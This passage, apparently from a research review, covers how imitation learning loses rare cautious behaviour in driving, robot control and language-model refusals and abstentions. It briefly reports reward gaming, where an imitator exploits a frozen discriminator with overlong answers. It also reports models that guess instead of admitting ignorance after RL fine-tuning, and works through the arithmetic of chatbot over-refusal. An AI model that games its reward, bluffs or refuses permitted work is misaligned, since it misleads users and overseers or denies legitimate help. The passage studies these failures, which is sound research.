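| Cloning with goals | 17.25% | 1.69% | 1.38 |
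| Cloning with selection | 1.84% | 0.35% | 5.28 |
| Cloning with both | 1.80% | 0.34% | 1.24 |
| MGAIL | 5.34% | 0.83% | 1.88 |
| MGAIL with goals | 4.16% | 0.76% | 1.55 |
| MGAIL with selection | 2.97% | 0.72% | 4.14 |
| MGAIL with both | 2.40% | 0.70% | 2.35 |
| Recorded drivers | 0.99% | 0.40% | – |

The recorded drivers' rates are above zero partly because of errors in detecting vehicles. For cloning, selection reduced collisions by a factor of nine but nearly doubled the turn mismatch, mainly because right turns became too rare. Using goals corrected the mismatch without increasing collisions again.

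The mismatch figures look small, but losing a rare act entirely would also produce only a small divergence. By the rule from the clerk's case, completely dropping turns that make up 1.5 percent of the total would give a divergence of about 0.0053, close to the value for cloning with selection.

Another common measure, the average distance between the recorded drive and the closest of 16 simulations of each scene, did not detect the problem. Selection slightly improved this score for cloning, from 2.16 to 2.07 meters, while making the distribution of turns less realistic. One good match among the 16 is enough for a low distance, so the score is weak evidence that a behavior occurs at the right frequency.

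Symphony's benefit was less clear on Waymo's public data. Selection raised the turn mismatch for cloning from 1.32 to 5.84, and adding goals lowered it only to 2.82, though the estimates were noisy. In a test with eight controlled vehicles on the company's own data, MGAIL without selection had a mismatch of 4.14, which goals reduced to 1.61. Igl and colleagues conclude that adversarial training had already caused mode collapse before any selection.

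Routes cannot preserve every kind of variety. A driver who waits for an oncoming car before turning left takes the same route as one who turns in front of it, so the discriminator can still eliminate the wait, and the turn measure would not change. Igl and colleagues leave measures of how often drivers pass or yield to future work.

### Yielding, waiting for a gap and hesitating

None of these driving studies measures whether an adversarial imitator yields, waits for a gap or hesitates as often as people do. Collision rates are a poor substitute because an imitator can avoid crashes by forcing other drivers to give way. In the 2017 simulator, cars approaching from behind would brake for the imitator, which made cutting in front of them less risky.

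A direct test could group the gaps in oncoming traffic by length and compare how often people and imitators wait at each length. Rare waiting is hard to measure, as well as to learn, because the test needs more gaps to detect the same relative difference. If people wait at 20 percent of four-second gaps and an imitator at 10 percent, the test would need about 200 such gaps from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. If the rates were 2 percent and 1 percent, it would need about 2,300 from each.

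Recordings also make yielding hard to test, because a replayed car can't yield to a vehicle that wasn't in the recording. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) reports that popular simulators still control the surrounding cars with simple rules or replay recorded trajectories. The survey also notes that earlier reviews neglected whether simulated drivers respond realistically when another vehicle departs from the recorded events, which a test of yielding must examine.

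Rahmani and colleagues also cover models that incorporate theories of attention and risk perception. Such a model might hesitate because it detects a danger, even if its training data contain few examples of hesitation. Researchers would still need to test whether it hesitates as often as people do.

### Rare emergencies

The response to a sudden danger is easier to test, because a designer can create the danger in a simulator. In *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2023) at the self-driving company Waabi trained an imitator in simulation, without adversarial training, to stay close to recorded human trajectories. They then tested it in highway scenes where another vehicle suddenly cut in or braked hard.

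The imitator collided in 0.9 percent of ordinary cases and 12.1 percent of rare ones. Penalizing collisions and driving off the road, and adding practice in simulated emergencies, reduced these rates to 0.4 and 3.6 percent. The rare cases were harder, so their higher collision rate does not by itself prove that rarity was the cause. But the improvement shows that the policy was capable of responses that the original imitator had failed to learn.

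The gain extended to new types of emergency, such as a car stopping completely on the highway. In that test, collisions fell from 11.8 to 5.0 percent. A policy trained only on the more difficult scenes from the existing recordings transferred poorly to the simulated emergencies and became worse at ordinary driving.

Without human examples, a policy trained only with a penalty for collisions and leaving the road slowed down too much. The penalty discouraged danger but didn't indicate how cautious people are, so Zhang and colleagues needed the recordings of human drivers to keep the policy's driving realistic.

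### Cars that stop and do not start again

Imitation can also produce too much caution. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found that cloned drivers sometimes stopped and failed to restart. They had learned from a scripted driver in CARLA, an urban driving simulator. The scripted driver slowed for pedestrians, stopped if one came within five meters and never overtook another car.

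The failure comes from the many frames recorded while a car is stationary. If a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and a camera records ten frames per second, about 299 of the 300 frames show it staying stopped, and only one shows it starting to move. A policy that takes its current speed as an input can match almost all of these frames by staying stopped whenever the speed is zero, but it then fails to move when the light turns green. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

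Kuefler and colleagues encountered a similar shortcut in highway driving. Their policies relied too heavily on the previous action when given it as an input, so the researchers removed that input.

More demonstrations made the inertia problem worse. Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and with more data, a larger share of runs failed because the car stayed still. In most conditions, training on 10 hours gave the best results. Extra recordings of the same common situations strengthened the link between being stopped and staying stopped.

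As a partial remedy, the researchers trained the network both to control the car and to predict its speed from the camera image, which encourages the network to notice visual cues such as traffic lights. In an unfamiliar town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66 to 90 percent on empty roads and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic, though some cars still failed to restart.

The problem is consistent with the idea that imitators lose rare acts. Stopping takes up many frames in these records while restarting takes up few, and the imitator loses the restart. Whether an imitator keeps an act depends on how often it appears in the training data, even if the common act is the cautious one.

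GAIL might correct this error, because it also compares how long the two drivers remain stationary. Suppose the demonstrator is stopped 20 percent of the time and the imitator 90 percent. If their behavior differs only in speed, a perfect discriminator gives an average reward of 0.20 for each stationary step and 2.20 for each moving one, which favors starting to move again. Codevilla and colleagues did not test this, because they trained all their own policies by cloning.

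Chance can affect how cautious a policy is, even when the training records are the same. Codevilla and colleagues compared two cloned policies that differed only in their random seed, which determined the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. In dense traffic, one often hit other vehicles, while the other crashed less but tended to stop even when there was no danger.

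## Rare costly runs in simulated robots: a disputed finding

An imitator that has lost a cautious behavior may still match the demonstrator in most runs, because most runs contain no danger. The loss should show up in its worst runs. In a simulator, researchers can score every run and compare the imitator's worst runs with the demonstrator's, even if they don't know which behaviors prevent disasters.

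### Measuring the worst runs

Value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR) are measures from finance that describe the tail of a set of outcomes, here the costliest fraction α of runs. VaR is the lowest cost that at least a fraction 1 − α of runs do not exceed. CVaR is the average cost of the runs in the tail.

Suppose a robot makes 100 deliveries. Ninety-five cost 1 unit each, four cost 10 because the robot bumps into something, and one costs 200 because it falls down a staircase. The average cost is 3.35. For the worst tenth, VaR is 1, because at least 90 deliveries cost no more than that. CVaR is the average cost of the ten worst deliveries, (200 + 4 × 10 + 5 × 1)/10, or 24.5. If the fall cost 2,000 instead, VaR would still be 1, but CVaR would rise to 204.5.

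Training algorithms use an equivalent formula, where C is the cost of a run and E is the average over runs:

CVaR = min over ν of { ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)]/α }

In the example, the minimum is at ν = 1, where the formula gives 1 + 2.35/0.1 = 24.5. A program can adjust ν during training along with the policy, so it doesn't have to sort the runs.

### GAIL's worst tenth

In *RAIL* (short for "risk-averse imitation learning"), Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) compared GAIL policies with their demonstrators on five simulated robot tasks. The demonstrators were policies that Ho and Ermon had trained by reinforcement learning. For each policy, Santara and colleagues simulated 50 runs and averaged the costs of the worst tenth. Costs are rewards with the sign reversed, so most are negative and lower is better.

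| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL | Risk-averse method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6.3 | 13.3 | 9.4 |
| Hopper | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 |
| Walker | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 |
| Humanoid | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 |

GAIL had the worse tail on four of the five tasks, and the gap was widest on Humanoid. An average score could easily hide such a gap. If the other nine tenths of runs had a cost of −9,900 for both Humanoid policies, the two overall averages would differ by only 3.5 percent.

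On Walker, GAIL's tail was better than the demonstrator's. Their VaRs were nearly the same, −5,314 for GAIL and −5,403 for the demonstrator, so the difference came from the very worst runs. The worst tenth of 50 runs is only five runs, and the published figures have no margins of error. For the Humanoid demonstrator, changing the cost of one of those five runs from −9,840 to −500 would change the CVaR by almost 1,900.

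The risk-averse method adds a CVaR penalty to GAIL's objective. Because the true cost is unknown during training, the method uses costs derived from the discriminator, so it penalizes the runs that look least like the demonstrator's. It had lower tail risk than GAIL on every task. But this kind of penalty would not restore the clerk's missing refusals when nothing on the screen explains them, because releasing a fraudulent payment then looks like releasing any other payment.

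### The reply

Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used the same GAIL code and did not see such poor tails. They found this unsurprising because the same action in the same state always had the same result in these deterministic tasks, so only the policy's random choices could make runs differ. But their tables cover only noisy versions of the tasks, so readers can't compare the two groups' GAIL scores directly.

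A deterministic task can still produce a heavy tail, because a walking policy draws its actions from a normal distribution and an unlucky series of draws can make the robot fall. The Humanoid demonstrator had a VaR of −9,840 and a CVaR of −4,591, so a few of its runs went badly wrong. But nothing external disturbed these robots, so their bad runs can't show that an imitator failed to respond to a sudden outside danger.

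Lacotte and colleagues also found an apparent error in the 2017 paper's mathematics. Training the discriminator in the risk-averse method requires calculating how a run's total cost changes when the cost of each state-action pair changes. The published formula gives a single number, (1 − γᴸ)/(1 − γ), which depends only on the discount factor γ and the run's length L. A correct gradient has a separate contribution from each pair the robot visited, so that the discriminator can learn which moments made the run costly. The error casts doubt on the risk-averse method's results, but it doesn't affect the GAIL scores, because plain GAIL has no CVaR term.

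### How a small mismatch can hide a bad tail

GAIL's objective offers little protection against rare, very costly runs, regardless of what happened in the 2017 experiments. Lacotte and colleagues proved this for occupancy measures compared by earth mover's distance, and for costs that change only gradually between similar state-action pairs. If two policies' occupancy measures lie within a distance d of each other, the worst-case difference between their CVaRs is at least d/α.

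For the worst hundredth of runs, α is 0.01 and the gap can reach at least 100d. Suppose an imitator matches its demonstrator in 99 runs out of 100, but its worst run costs 5 units more than the demonstrator's worst run. Its average cost is then only 0.05 higher, while its CVaR is 5 higher. This can happen with a distance of d = 0.05.

The theorem shows that GAIL's errors can be concentrated in the worst runs, but not that they will be. Lacotte and colleagues used the worst 30 percent of runs in their experiments, and for that fraction the factor 1/α is only 3.3.

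An imitator can have a worse tail even when d is zero, if the demonstrator uses memory and the imitator doesn't. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) give an example in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*. The demonstrator first receives 0 or 1 point with equal probability, then collects a point later only if it received 0, so its total is always 1. An imitator without memory can't tell whether it received the first point. To match the demonstrator's occupancy measure, it must collect the later point half the time. It still averages 1 point, but it scores 0 in a quarter of runs, 1 in half and 2 in a quarter.

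A driver who takes fewer risks for the rest of a trip after a near miss behaves similarly. An imitator that sees only the current traffic could be careful just as often, but on the wrong trips. Rarity does not cause this loss, since the demonstrator in the example passes up the second point in half of all runs.

More data alone doesn't solve the problem. Lazzati and Metelli generated 50 small random tasks with demonstrators that used memory, and measured the earth mover's distance between the demonstrator's and the imitator's distributions of total scores. For behavioral cloning, this distance was 0.069 with 1,000 demonstrations and 0.068 with 10,000. When they also gave the cloned policy its score so far, the same increase in data reduced the distance from 0.012 to 0.005. This requires knowing the demonstrator's reward. When the demonstrators didn't use memory, ordinary behavioral cloning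 worked best.

### Matching the demonstrator's risk

Lacotte and colleagues' own method compares the two policies' tails as well as their averages. For each policy, it adds λ times the CVaR to the average cost, which gives the worst runs extra weight. With α = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, a run in the worst 30 percent counts 2.7 times as much as a run outside that group. The discriminator compares the demonstrator's weighted runs with the imitator's.

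The 2017 method gives extra weight only to the imitator's worst runs and compares them with the demonstrator's unweighted behavior, so even a perfect copy would usually show a mismatch. This may explain why some of its policies had better tails than their demonstrators, a difference that is desirable in a robot but is still a failure to imitate.

Matching the tail takes more demonstrations because only runs in the tail provide information about it. Lacotte and colleagues used 100, compared with the 1 to 20 they cite for Ho and Ermon's experiments. Of those 100, 30 fall in the worst 30 percent, but only one falls in the worst 1 percent. Collecting 30 demonstrations from that smaller tail would take about 3,000 in total.

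The researchers added noise to four tasks to make risk meaningful. In CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, pushing in one particular direction had a 20 percent chance of producing a force between zero and eight times the normal one. In Pendulum, the motor sometimes turned harder than intended. The demonstrators for these two tasks had learned to keep both average cost and CVaR low. The researchers averaged the scores of the last 100 policies from each of ten training runs, testing each policy 300 times. CVaR here covers the worst 30 percent.

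| Task | Average, demonstrator | Average, GAIL | CVaR, demonstrator | CVaR, GAIL | CVaR, 2017 method | CVaR, matched risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | −333 | −296 | −294 | −109 | −163 | −208 |
| Pendulum | 162 | 907 | 401 | 1,495 | 1,527 | 1,419 |
| Hopper | −6,096 | −5,428 | −5,590 | −4,913 | −5,141 | −5,202 |
| Walker | −7,651 | −6,542 | −6,440 | −5,341 | −6,012 | −6,111 |

GAIL's tail was worse than the demonstrator's on all four tasks, so the reply supports the general finding even though it disputes the original evidence. But a policy can have a worse tail because it is worse overall, without a special problem with rare events. GAIL was somewhat worse overall on Hopper, where it trailed the demonstrator by 668 on average and 677 in the tail, and on Walker, where the gaps were 1,109 and 1,099. On Pendulum, no method came close to the demonstrator. CartPole shows the clearest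 tail problem, with gaps of 37 on average and 185 in the tail.

Even there, much of the gap depended on when training stopped. Counting only the ten late policies with the best CVaR, GAIL scored −258, compared with −278 for the risk-matching method and −294 for the demonstrator. But a user who doesn't know the true cost couldn't identify those ten policies. In the main comparison, the risk-matching method's lead over the 2017 method on Hopper and Walker was well within the margin of error.

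### Clumsy control or lost caution

Neither paper identified a cautious act that the demonstrator performed and GAIL dropped. All the demonstrators were trained policies, with no human habits of hesitating or deferring. A robot that places its feet slightly less accurately than its demonstrator will also fall more often, so imprecise movement alone can produce a heavy tail of costly runs. To distinguish this from lost caution, researchers would have to examine what each robot did just before its costly runs went wrong.

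The noise in Hopper and Walker makes it even harder to connect the result with caution. Lacotte and colleagues added it to the cost without changing how the robot moved. They grouped the demonstrator's state-action pairs into 15 clusters and made costs more variable in the clusters it visited less, reasoning that the demonstrator considered those regions risky. But the demonstrator rarely needs a cautious act such as an emergency stop, so the formula would wrongly treat it as risky.

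A normal tail wouldn't prove that an imitator had kept its caution, either. If a danger arises in one run in 1,000, a test of 50 runs has a 5 percent chance of including it, and a test of 300 runs has a 26 percent chance. When it occurs at that rate, the CVaR of the worst 30 percent includes only 1/300 of its extra cost, because it averages over 300 of every 1,000 runs.

### Later work on tail risk

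Some researchers limit the average cost instead of the tail. Shao, Varakantham and Cheng (2024), in *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning*, report that leading imitation methods poorly copy demonstrators who work under a cost limit. GAIL was one of their baselines. Their method requires the imitator's average cost to be no higher than the demonstrator's. The delivery robot that falls down a staircase once in 100 trips would meet the same limit as a robot with a cost of 3.35 on every trip.

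Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built tasks in which caution reduced the risk of large penalties. Each step that a simulated HalfCheetah ran above a certain speed carried a one-in-ten chance of a 70-point penalty, representing a catastrophic failure. Hopper and Walker risked similar penalties if they leaned too far. The demonstrators had learned to limit their worst outcomes, and the imitators received ten demonstrations with no record of the penalties.

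Behavioral cloning scored 2,828 on HalfCheetah, where the demonstrator scored 3,540, and 346 on Hopper, where the demonstrator scored 892. The paper's own method, which infers a distribution of possible rewards for each action and trains a policy to avoid the bad outcomes, scored 3,469 on HalfCheetah and 886 on Hopper. The comparison left out GAIL because the imitators had to learn without practicing in the environment. These are average scores, so they don't show how often each robot exceeded the speed threshold. Although the penalty was rare in these demonstrations, the protective behavior probably was not, because a robot that avoids high speeds does so throughout a run.

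Researchers still rarely test how imitators fail. *TAIL-Safe* (2026), which presents a monitor for robot policies, calls discussion of their failures "nascent" and notes that the field has traditionally measured task success.

In *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026) put a tail constraint directly into imitation, without a discriminator. They trained a simulated drone on ten flights by a demonstrator that followed a circle, and added a penalty that applies when the CVaR of the drone's predicted position, under the worst disturbance they allowed for, crosses the edge of a safe area. Policies trained without the penalty entered the unsafe region even with no disturbance. The drone trained with it followed the circle closely in safe places but left the circle near the boundary. The researchers had specified that boundary, so the drone did not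 learn this caution from its demonstrator.

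## Language models: does training drop "I don't know" and "I won't"?

Researchers have to infer a robot's caution from its movements, but a language model usually declines a request in words, so they can count refusals ("I won't") and admissions of ignorance ("I don't know"), which they call abstentions. The reason for declining is also easier to see, because the imitator receives the same dangerous request or unanswerable question as the demonstrator. Most of these cases therefore resemble the clerk's requests with a fraud warning.

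Admitting ignorance is harder to copy, because whether "I don't know" is the right reply depends on what the speaker knows. Suppose a large model knows the answers to 90 percent of questions and says "I don't know" to the rest, while a smaller model that imitates it knows only 60 percent. If the smaller model perfectly copies the larger one's choices about which questions to answer, it will answer 90 percent of them and guess on at least 30 percent. It will say "I don't know" as often as the larger model does, but less often than it should, given how much less it knows.

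### Copying a chatbot with a discriminator

Companies often let customers see a model's answers but not the probabilities behind them. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, adapted adversarial imitation to this case. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), trains a small language model to imitate OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat.

1. Collect one GPT-5-Chat answer to each of about 200,000 prompts.
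2. Train the imitator on these answers once by ordinary supervised learning, and train the discriminator alongside it.
3. Have the imitator write eight answers to each prompt, and have the discriminator give each answer a single score.
4. Use GRPO, the algorithm described earlier, to make answers that beat their group's average more probable.
5. Update the discriminator so that it scores GPT-5-Chat's answer above the imitator's answers to the same prompt, then return to step 3.

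Each answer receives one score as its reward, regardless of length, so a two-sentence refusal doesn't lose reward by being short, unlike the clerk's one-step refusals.

GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave the largest imitator 52.1 points on held-out prompts, compared with 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat and 50.6 for a version trained only by supervised learning. Ye and colleagues' only test of which modes survive was a toy problem. The demonstrator's distribution over ten outputs had several peaks, and the imitator could produce only a single bell curve. Supervised learning spread the curve over all the outputs, while GAD concentrated it on the peaks the imitator could reach. One bell curve cannot match several peaks exactly, so the result repeats the standard example of fitting one curve to two humps. A language model can represent far more modes than a bell curve.

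Ye and colleagues did not measure refusals or abstentions, and they do not report how many of the 200,000 prompts GPT-5-Chat declined. Their evaluation might also have worked against refusals. The judge rated helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring version of each model whose answers weren't too long. They could therefore have chosen a version that declined less often than GPT-5-Chat over one that declined as often.

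GAD's imitation was far from exact, as the length of its answers shows. On the held-out prompts, GPT-5-Chat's answers averaged 329 tokens (words or parts of words), the supervised imitator's 319 and the GAD imitator's 439. On another set of prompts, GAD's answers were 77 percent longer than GPT-5-Chat's. Refusals tend to be short, so the longer answers are a reason to count refusals, though average length can't show whether any disappeared.

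The discriminator has to keep learning for this method to work. When Ye and colleagues froze it, the imitator began to exploit its errors after about 300 training steps, producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. A frozen discriminator also can't raise its score for a behavior that the imitator has begun to produce less often.

### What a rare refusal earns

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, derived GAD's ideal reward. Let p be the demonstrator's probability of an answer and q the imitator's. The discriminator's loss is smallest when the scores of any two answers, i and j, differ by log(pᵢ/qᵢ) − log(pⱼ/qⱼ). Up to a constant for each prompt, the reward is therefore

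log(p/q)

This is AIRL's reward when the discriminator is perfect. It rises without limit as a demonstrated answer becomes rarer in the imitator's output, so it discourages mode dropping.

The researchers then changed the discriminator's training data. In ordinary GAD, the discriminator compares GPT-5-Chat's answers only with the imitator's latest ones, so it can forget earlier failures. The researchers instead drew half of each batch from a pool of recent comparisons. One of their illustrations gives the imitator's possible answers as a correct one, an invented one and an "unhelpful refusal," which presents the refusal as a fault to correct.

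The pool has a side effect on refusals that the demonstrator does make. Suppose the demonstrator refuses a certain kind of prompt 2 percent of the time, and until recently the imitator did too. The table shows how much more reward the imitator gets for refusing than for giving any other answer as its refusals become rarer.

| Imitator's refusal rate | Refusal's lead, latest answers only | Refusal's lead, half from the pool | Groups of eight without a refusal |
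|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 85% |
| 0.2% | 2.3 | 0.6 | 98% |
| 0.02% | 4.6 | 0.7 | 99.8% |

The lead can't rise much above 0.7 while the pool still contains the earlier refusals. But the pool covers only about 16 training steps, so this limit soon disappears.

GRPO imposes a more lasting limit. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, no advantage can exceed about 2.6, the square root of 7, however large the reward. If the other seven answers get the same reward, a single refusal reaches this maximum whether its reward is 0.6 or 4.6 higher than theirs. The discriminator may assign higher rewards to refusals as they become rarer, but the policy update doesn't grow with those rewards. The overall push toward refusals therefore shrinks roughly in proportion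 to the imitator's refusal rate.

The supervised first pass reduces the danger. If GPT-5-Chat always declines a certain kind of request, the imitator should already decline most such requests when adversarial training begins, and nearly every group will contain a refusal. Refusals are more likely to be lost on prompts that GPT-5-Chat declines only occasionally.

Ma and colleagues found that their pool raised average scores from three AI judges by 1.0 to 2.0 points over ordinary GAD. They tested the imitators with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. If an imitator would refuse a prompt 2 percent of the time, such a test would almost never show the refusal.

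### Learning to reason from demonstrations

Other researchers use discriminators to teach models to solve problems step by step. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained one language model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer. The critic compares that answer with an expert's and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The policy receives a reward of 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer, a smaller reward for a tie and nothing otherwise.

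With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method solved 57.5 percent of a set of math problems, compared with 49.3 percent for the best alternative that didn't use a program to check answers. Its poems beat the expert's in 25 percent of comparisons, up from 5.9 percent after supervised learning. These two tasks and the third, an arithmetic puzzle, all call for an answer, so accuracy and win rates on them don't measure whether a model would still answer "I don't know."

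Cai and colleagues derived their method from the goal of making the expert's answers as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimizing forward KL, which favors covering every mode. But their critic's reward can't exceed 1, so unlike log(p/q), it can't keep rising as the policy becomes less likely to do something the expert does.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a discriminator trained to tell the expert's reasoning from the policy's will mostly learn differences of style. They instead train the discriminator to separate good reasoning from bad, counting the policy's reasoning as good if its final answer agrees with the expert's and bad if it doesn't. They also use deliberately corrupted copies of the expert's reasoning as bad examples. With the best of three ways of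 spacing the rewards, the method beat supervised learning in seven of nine combinations of model and test.

This labeling loses some of the protection against mode dropping. If the expert answered a question, "I don't know" and a wrong guess both count as bad examples because they disagree with the expert. If the expert abstained, abstaining counts as a good example, but the label doesn't depend on whether the policy abstains too rarely overall.

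*Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses mode collapse directly. Its generated samples often began with the same words and then diverged, which the paper treats as evidence against collapse. This variety is weak evidence that the model still refuses, because a refusal usually differs from compliance in its first few words. A model that never refuses could still write many different answers that all begin by agreeing to help.

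### Abstention under ordinary reinforcement learning

The clearest measurement of models saying "I don't know" less often after training comes from a method without a discriminator, standard reinforcement fine-tuning. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) tested four language models before and after this training on three sets of unanswerable questions, two mathematical and one factual. Every model refused to answer substantially less often on every set. On one of the mathematical sets, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30 percent of the questions before training and 8 percent after.

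A common reward scheme would produce this result even if abstaining were frequent. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward. If every training problem has an answer, abstaining is also never correct during training, so the model can learn to answer every question, including those that have no answer.

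The reward here disfavors abstention, so the fall from 30 to 8 percent isn't evidence that rarity alone removes an act. In their 2026 result on expected return, by contrast, Sinha and colleagues showed that a rarer outcome can become less likely even when it earns as much reward as the others.

### Simulated customers who stay interested

Developers also use language models to play human users, mainly to test chatbots without recruiting people. Most of these simulated users are prompted general-purpose models, and they are more agreeable than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found polite wording in 49.0 percent of the turns GPT-4o wrote as a user and 15.3 percent of human turns. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found 39.2 percent for simulated users and 19.9 percent for people. According to *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), real shoppers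 wrote more bluntly, using words such as "fake" and "broken." These figures concern manner more than caution, since a polite person can still refuse.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) came closer to measuring refusal. It used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent for a Chinese matchmaking service and parents of unmarried adults, 793 of whom eventually paid. At selected points in 374 conversations, a language model received the real conversation so far and the parent's profile, then wrote the parent's next message. A second model classified the real and simulated messages by how close the parent seemed to buying.

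| Messages | Real parents | Simulated parents |
|---|---|---|
| Non-buyers resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Non-buyers considering the offer | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Buyers resisting | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Buyers considering the offer | 33.7% | 46.6% |

In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy," while the simulated one asked about the price. After a sales pitch, simulated parents considered the offer 75 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for real parents, so a sales agent trained on the simulated parents would learn that pressure works better than it does.

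Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. This almost closed the gap in resistance among non-buyers, but simulated buyers now seemed less interested than real ones. On a five-step scale from resisting to deciding, simulated non-buyers had scored 0.40 too high and buyers 0.09 too high. After the change, non-buyers scored 0.10 too high and buyers 0.19 too low. Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to resist but had not learned which customers should. The simulator resembles the clerk's imitator that declined the right number of requests but chose them at random.

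That conclusion is too strong, because even a perfect simulator would show some of this pattern. A real parent who won't buy knows things that are missing from the conversation so far, such as how much the family can afford. The simulator can only produce the typical reply to that conversation, which will show too much interest for people who later refuse and too little for people who later pay. The first simulator provides better evidence, because its replies showed too much interest on average across both groups.

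Chen compared messages only at points where the real parent had replied, so despite the paper's title, the experiment did not measure whether the simulators would walk away from the conversation. The simulators were also prompted rather than trained on the parents' conversations, so the results can't show which behaviors imitation training drops.

### A discriminator that restored variety

*DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) trained simulated users adversarially, and its results suggest that a discriminator doesn't always narrow behavior. The demonstrators were real users of Ash, a mental health chatbot. The researchers first trained a language model on up to 160,000 conversations by supervised learning, then repeated an adversarial procedure three times.

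After each user message, a discriminator estimated the probability p that the conversation was real. Each message was rewarded according to how much it raised the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). For the two lowest-scoring messages in a conversation, the simulator wrote eight alternatives. Training then made the best alternative more probable than the worst, but only if the best raised the discriminator's estimate and the worst lowered it.

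Supervised learning reduced variety. The share of two-word phrases that were not repeats within a conversation was 0.872 for real users, 0.782 after training on 40,000 conversations, and 0.728 after 160,000. Zhu and colleagues attribute this decline to the model learning common patterns at the expense of rare ones. Three rounds of adversarial training raised the share to 0.841. People who tried to pick the real conversation from a pair were right 67 percent of the time before these rounds and 55 percent after, where 50 percent is chance.

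The simulated users also became more useful for finding a chatbot's faults. Across 14 versions of the chatbot, the correlation between problem rates with simulated users and with real users rose from 0.53 to 0.82 after the second round, then fell to 0.78 after the third. Zhu and colleagues report that untrained simulators were unrealistically compliant and that resistant behavior appeared only after training on real conversations.

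In a second test, on recorded conversations about booking hotels, trains and similar services, adversarial training doubled the variety of two-word phrases. The share of simulated conversations that the evaluation counted as successful fell from 98.3 to 93.0 percent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the simulated users may have become less compliant. The fall could have other causes, though, because the simulator determined when a conversation was complete and the evaluation did not check the system's answers.

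A simulated user could word its replies in many ways and still accept advice every time. The method also can't reward resistance that the simulator never writes. If the simulator resists only 2 percent of the time, a set of eight alternatives will usually contain no resistance. *DIAL* probably benefited from starting with a supervised model that already resisted sometimes.

Later work supports training on real users but disagrees about whether to train the discriminator or prompt a model to judge. *TRACER* (2026) reports that general-purpose models playing customers were too cooperative and revealed too much at once, while its trained simulator was closer to real customers, who were terse and revealed information gradually. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) rewards a simulator when a large language model can't distinguish its reply from the real user's, and found that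 this produced more human-like replies than training on likelihood or similarity. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that prompted judges of this kind make simulated users less natural, and trains a discriminator instead. A judge that doesn't learn from the simulator's output may not detect that a behavior has become too rare, because each reply can look human by itself.

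### When caution becomes too common

Early neural dialogue systems overused "I don't know" because it was a common reply in their training data and fit almost any question. If people answer a question with "I don't know" 5 percent of the time and otherwise choose evenly among 100 specific replies, each specific reply has a probability of 0.95 percent. A system that always gives the most probable reply will say "I don't know" every time, 20 times as often as people do.

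Always picking the most likely act removes the clerk's refusals because handling the request was counted as a single act. When the alternatives to caution take many forms, the same rule can make caution more common. Cautious replies are often stock phrases, while helpful ones differ with every question, so a stock phrase can be the most likely reply even when most replies are helpful. The cloned cars that failed to restart are a similar case, because the cautious act was the most common one in their data.

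Chatbots can also refuse too much, by declining harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Suppose 1 percent of requests are dangerous, and a demonstrator refuses only those. An imitator that refuses 90 percent of the dangerous requests and 2 percent of the harmless ones declines 2.9 percent overall. It refuses almost three times as often as the demonstrator, yet it complies with one dangerous request in ten. Someone who looked only at the overall refusal rate would think the imitator was too cautious and miss the dangerous requests it accepts.

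Reinforcement learning can raise abstention as readily as lower it, depending on the reward. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention r, the best policy abstains whenever its chance of being right is below r. With r = 0, abstaining never earns more than answering. With r = 0.3, the policy abstains on questions it would probably get wrong, and with r = 0.7, it abstains even on questions it would get right two times in three.

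### From these results to adversarial imitation

Ordinary reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation both update a policy toward higher expected reward, using only the answers the policy produces. Once a model has almost stopped saying "I don't know," the gradient for that answer therefore vanishes under both methods, as it did in the clerk's case.

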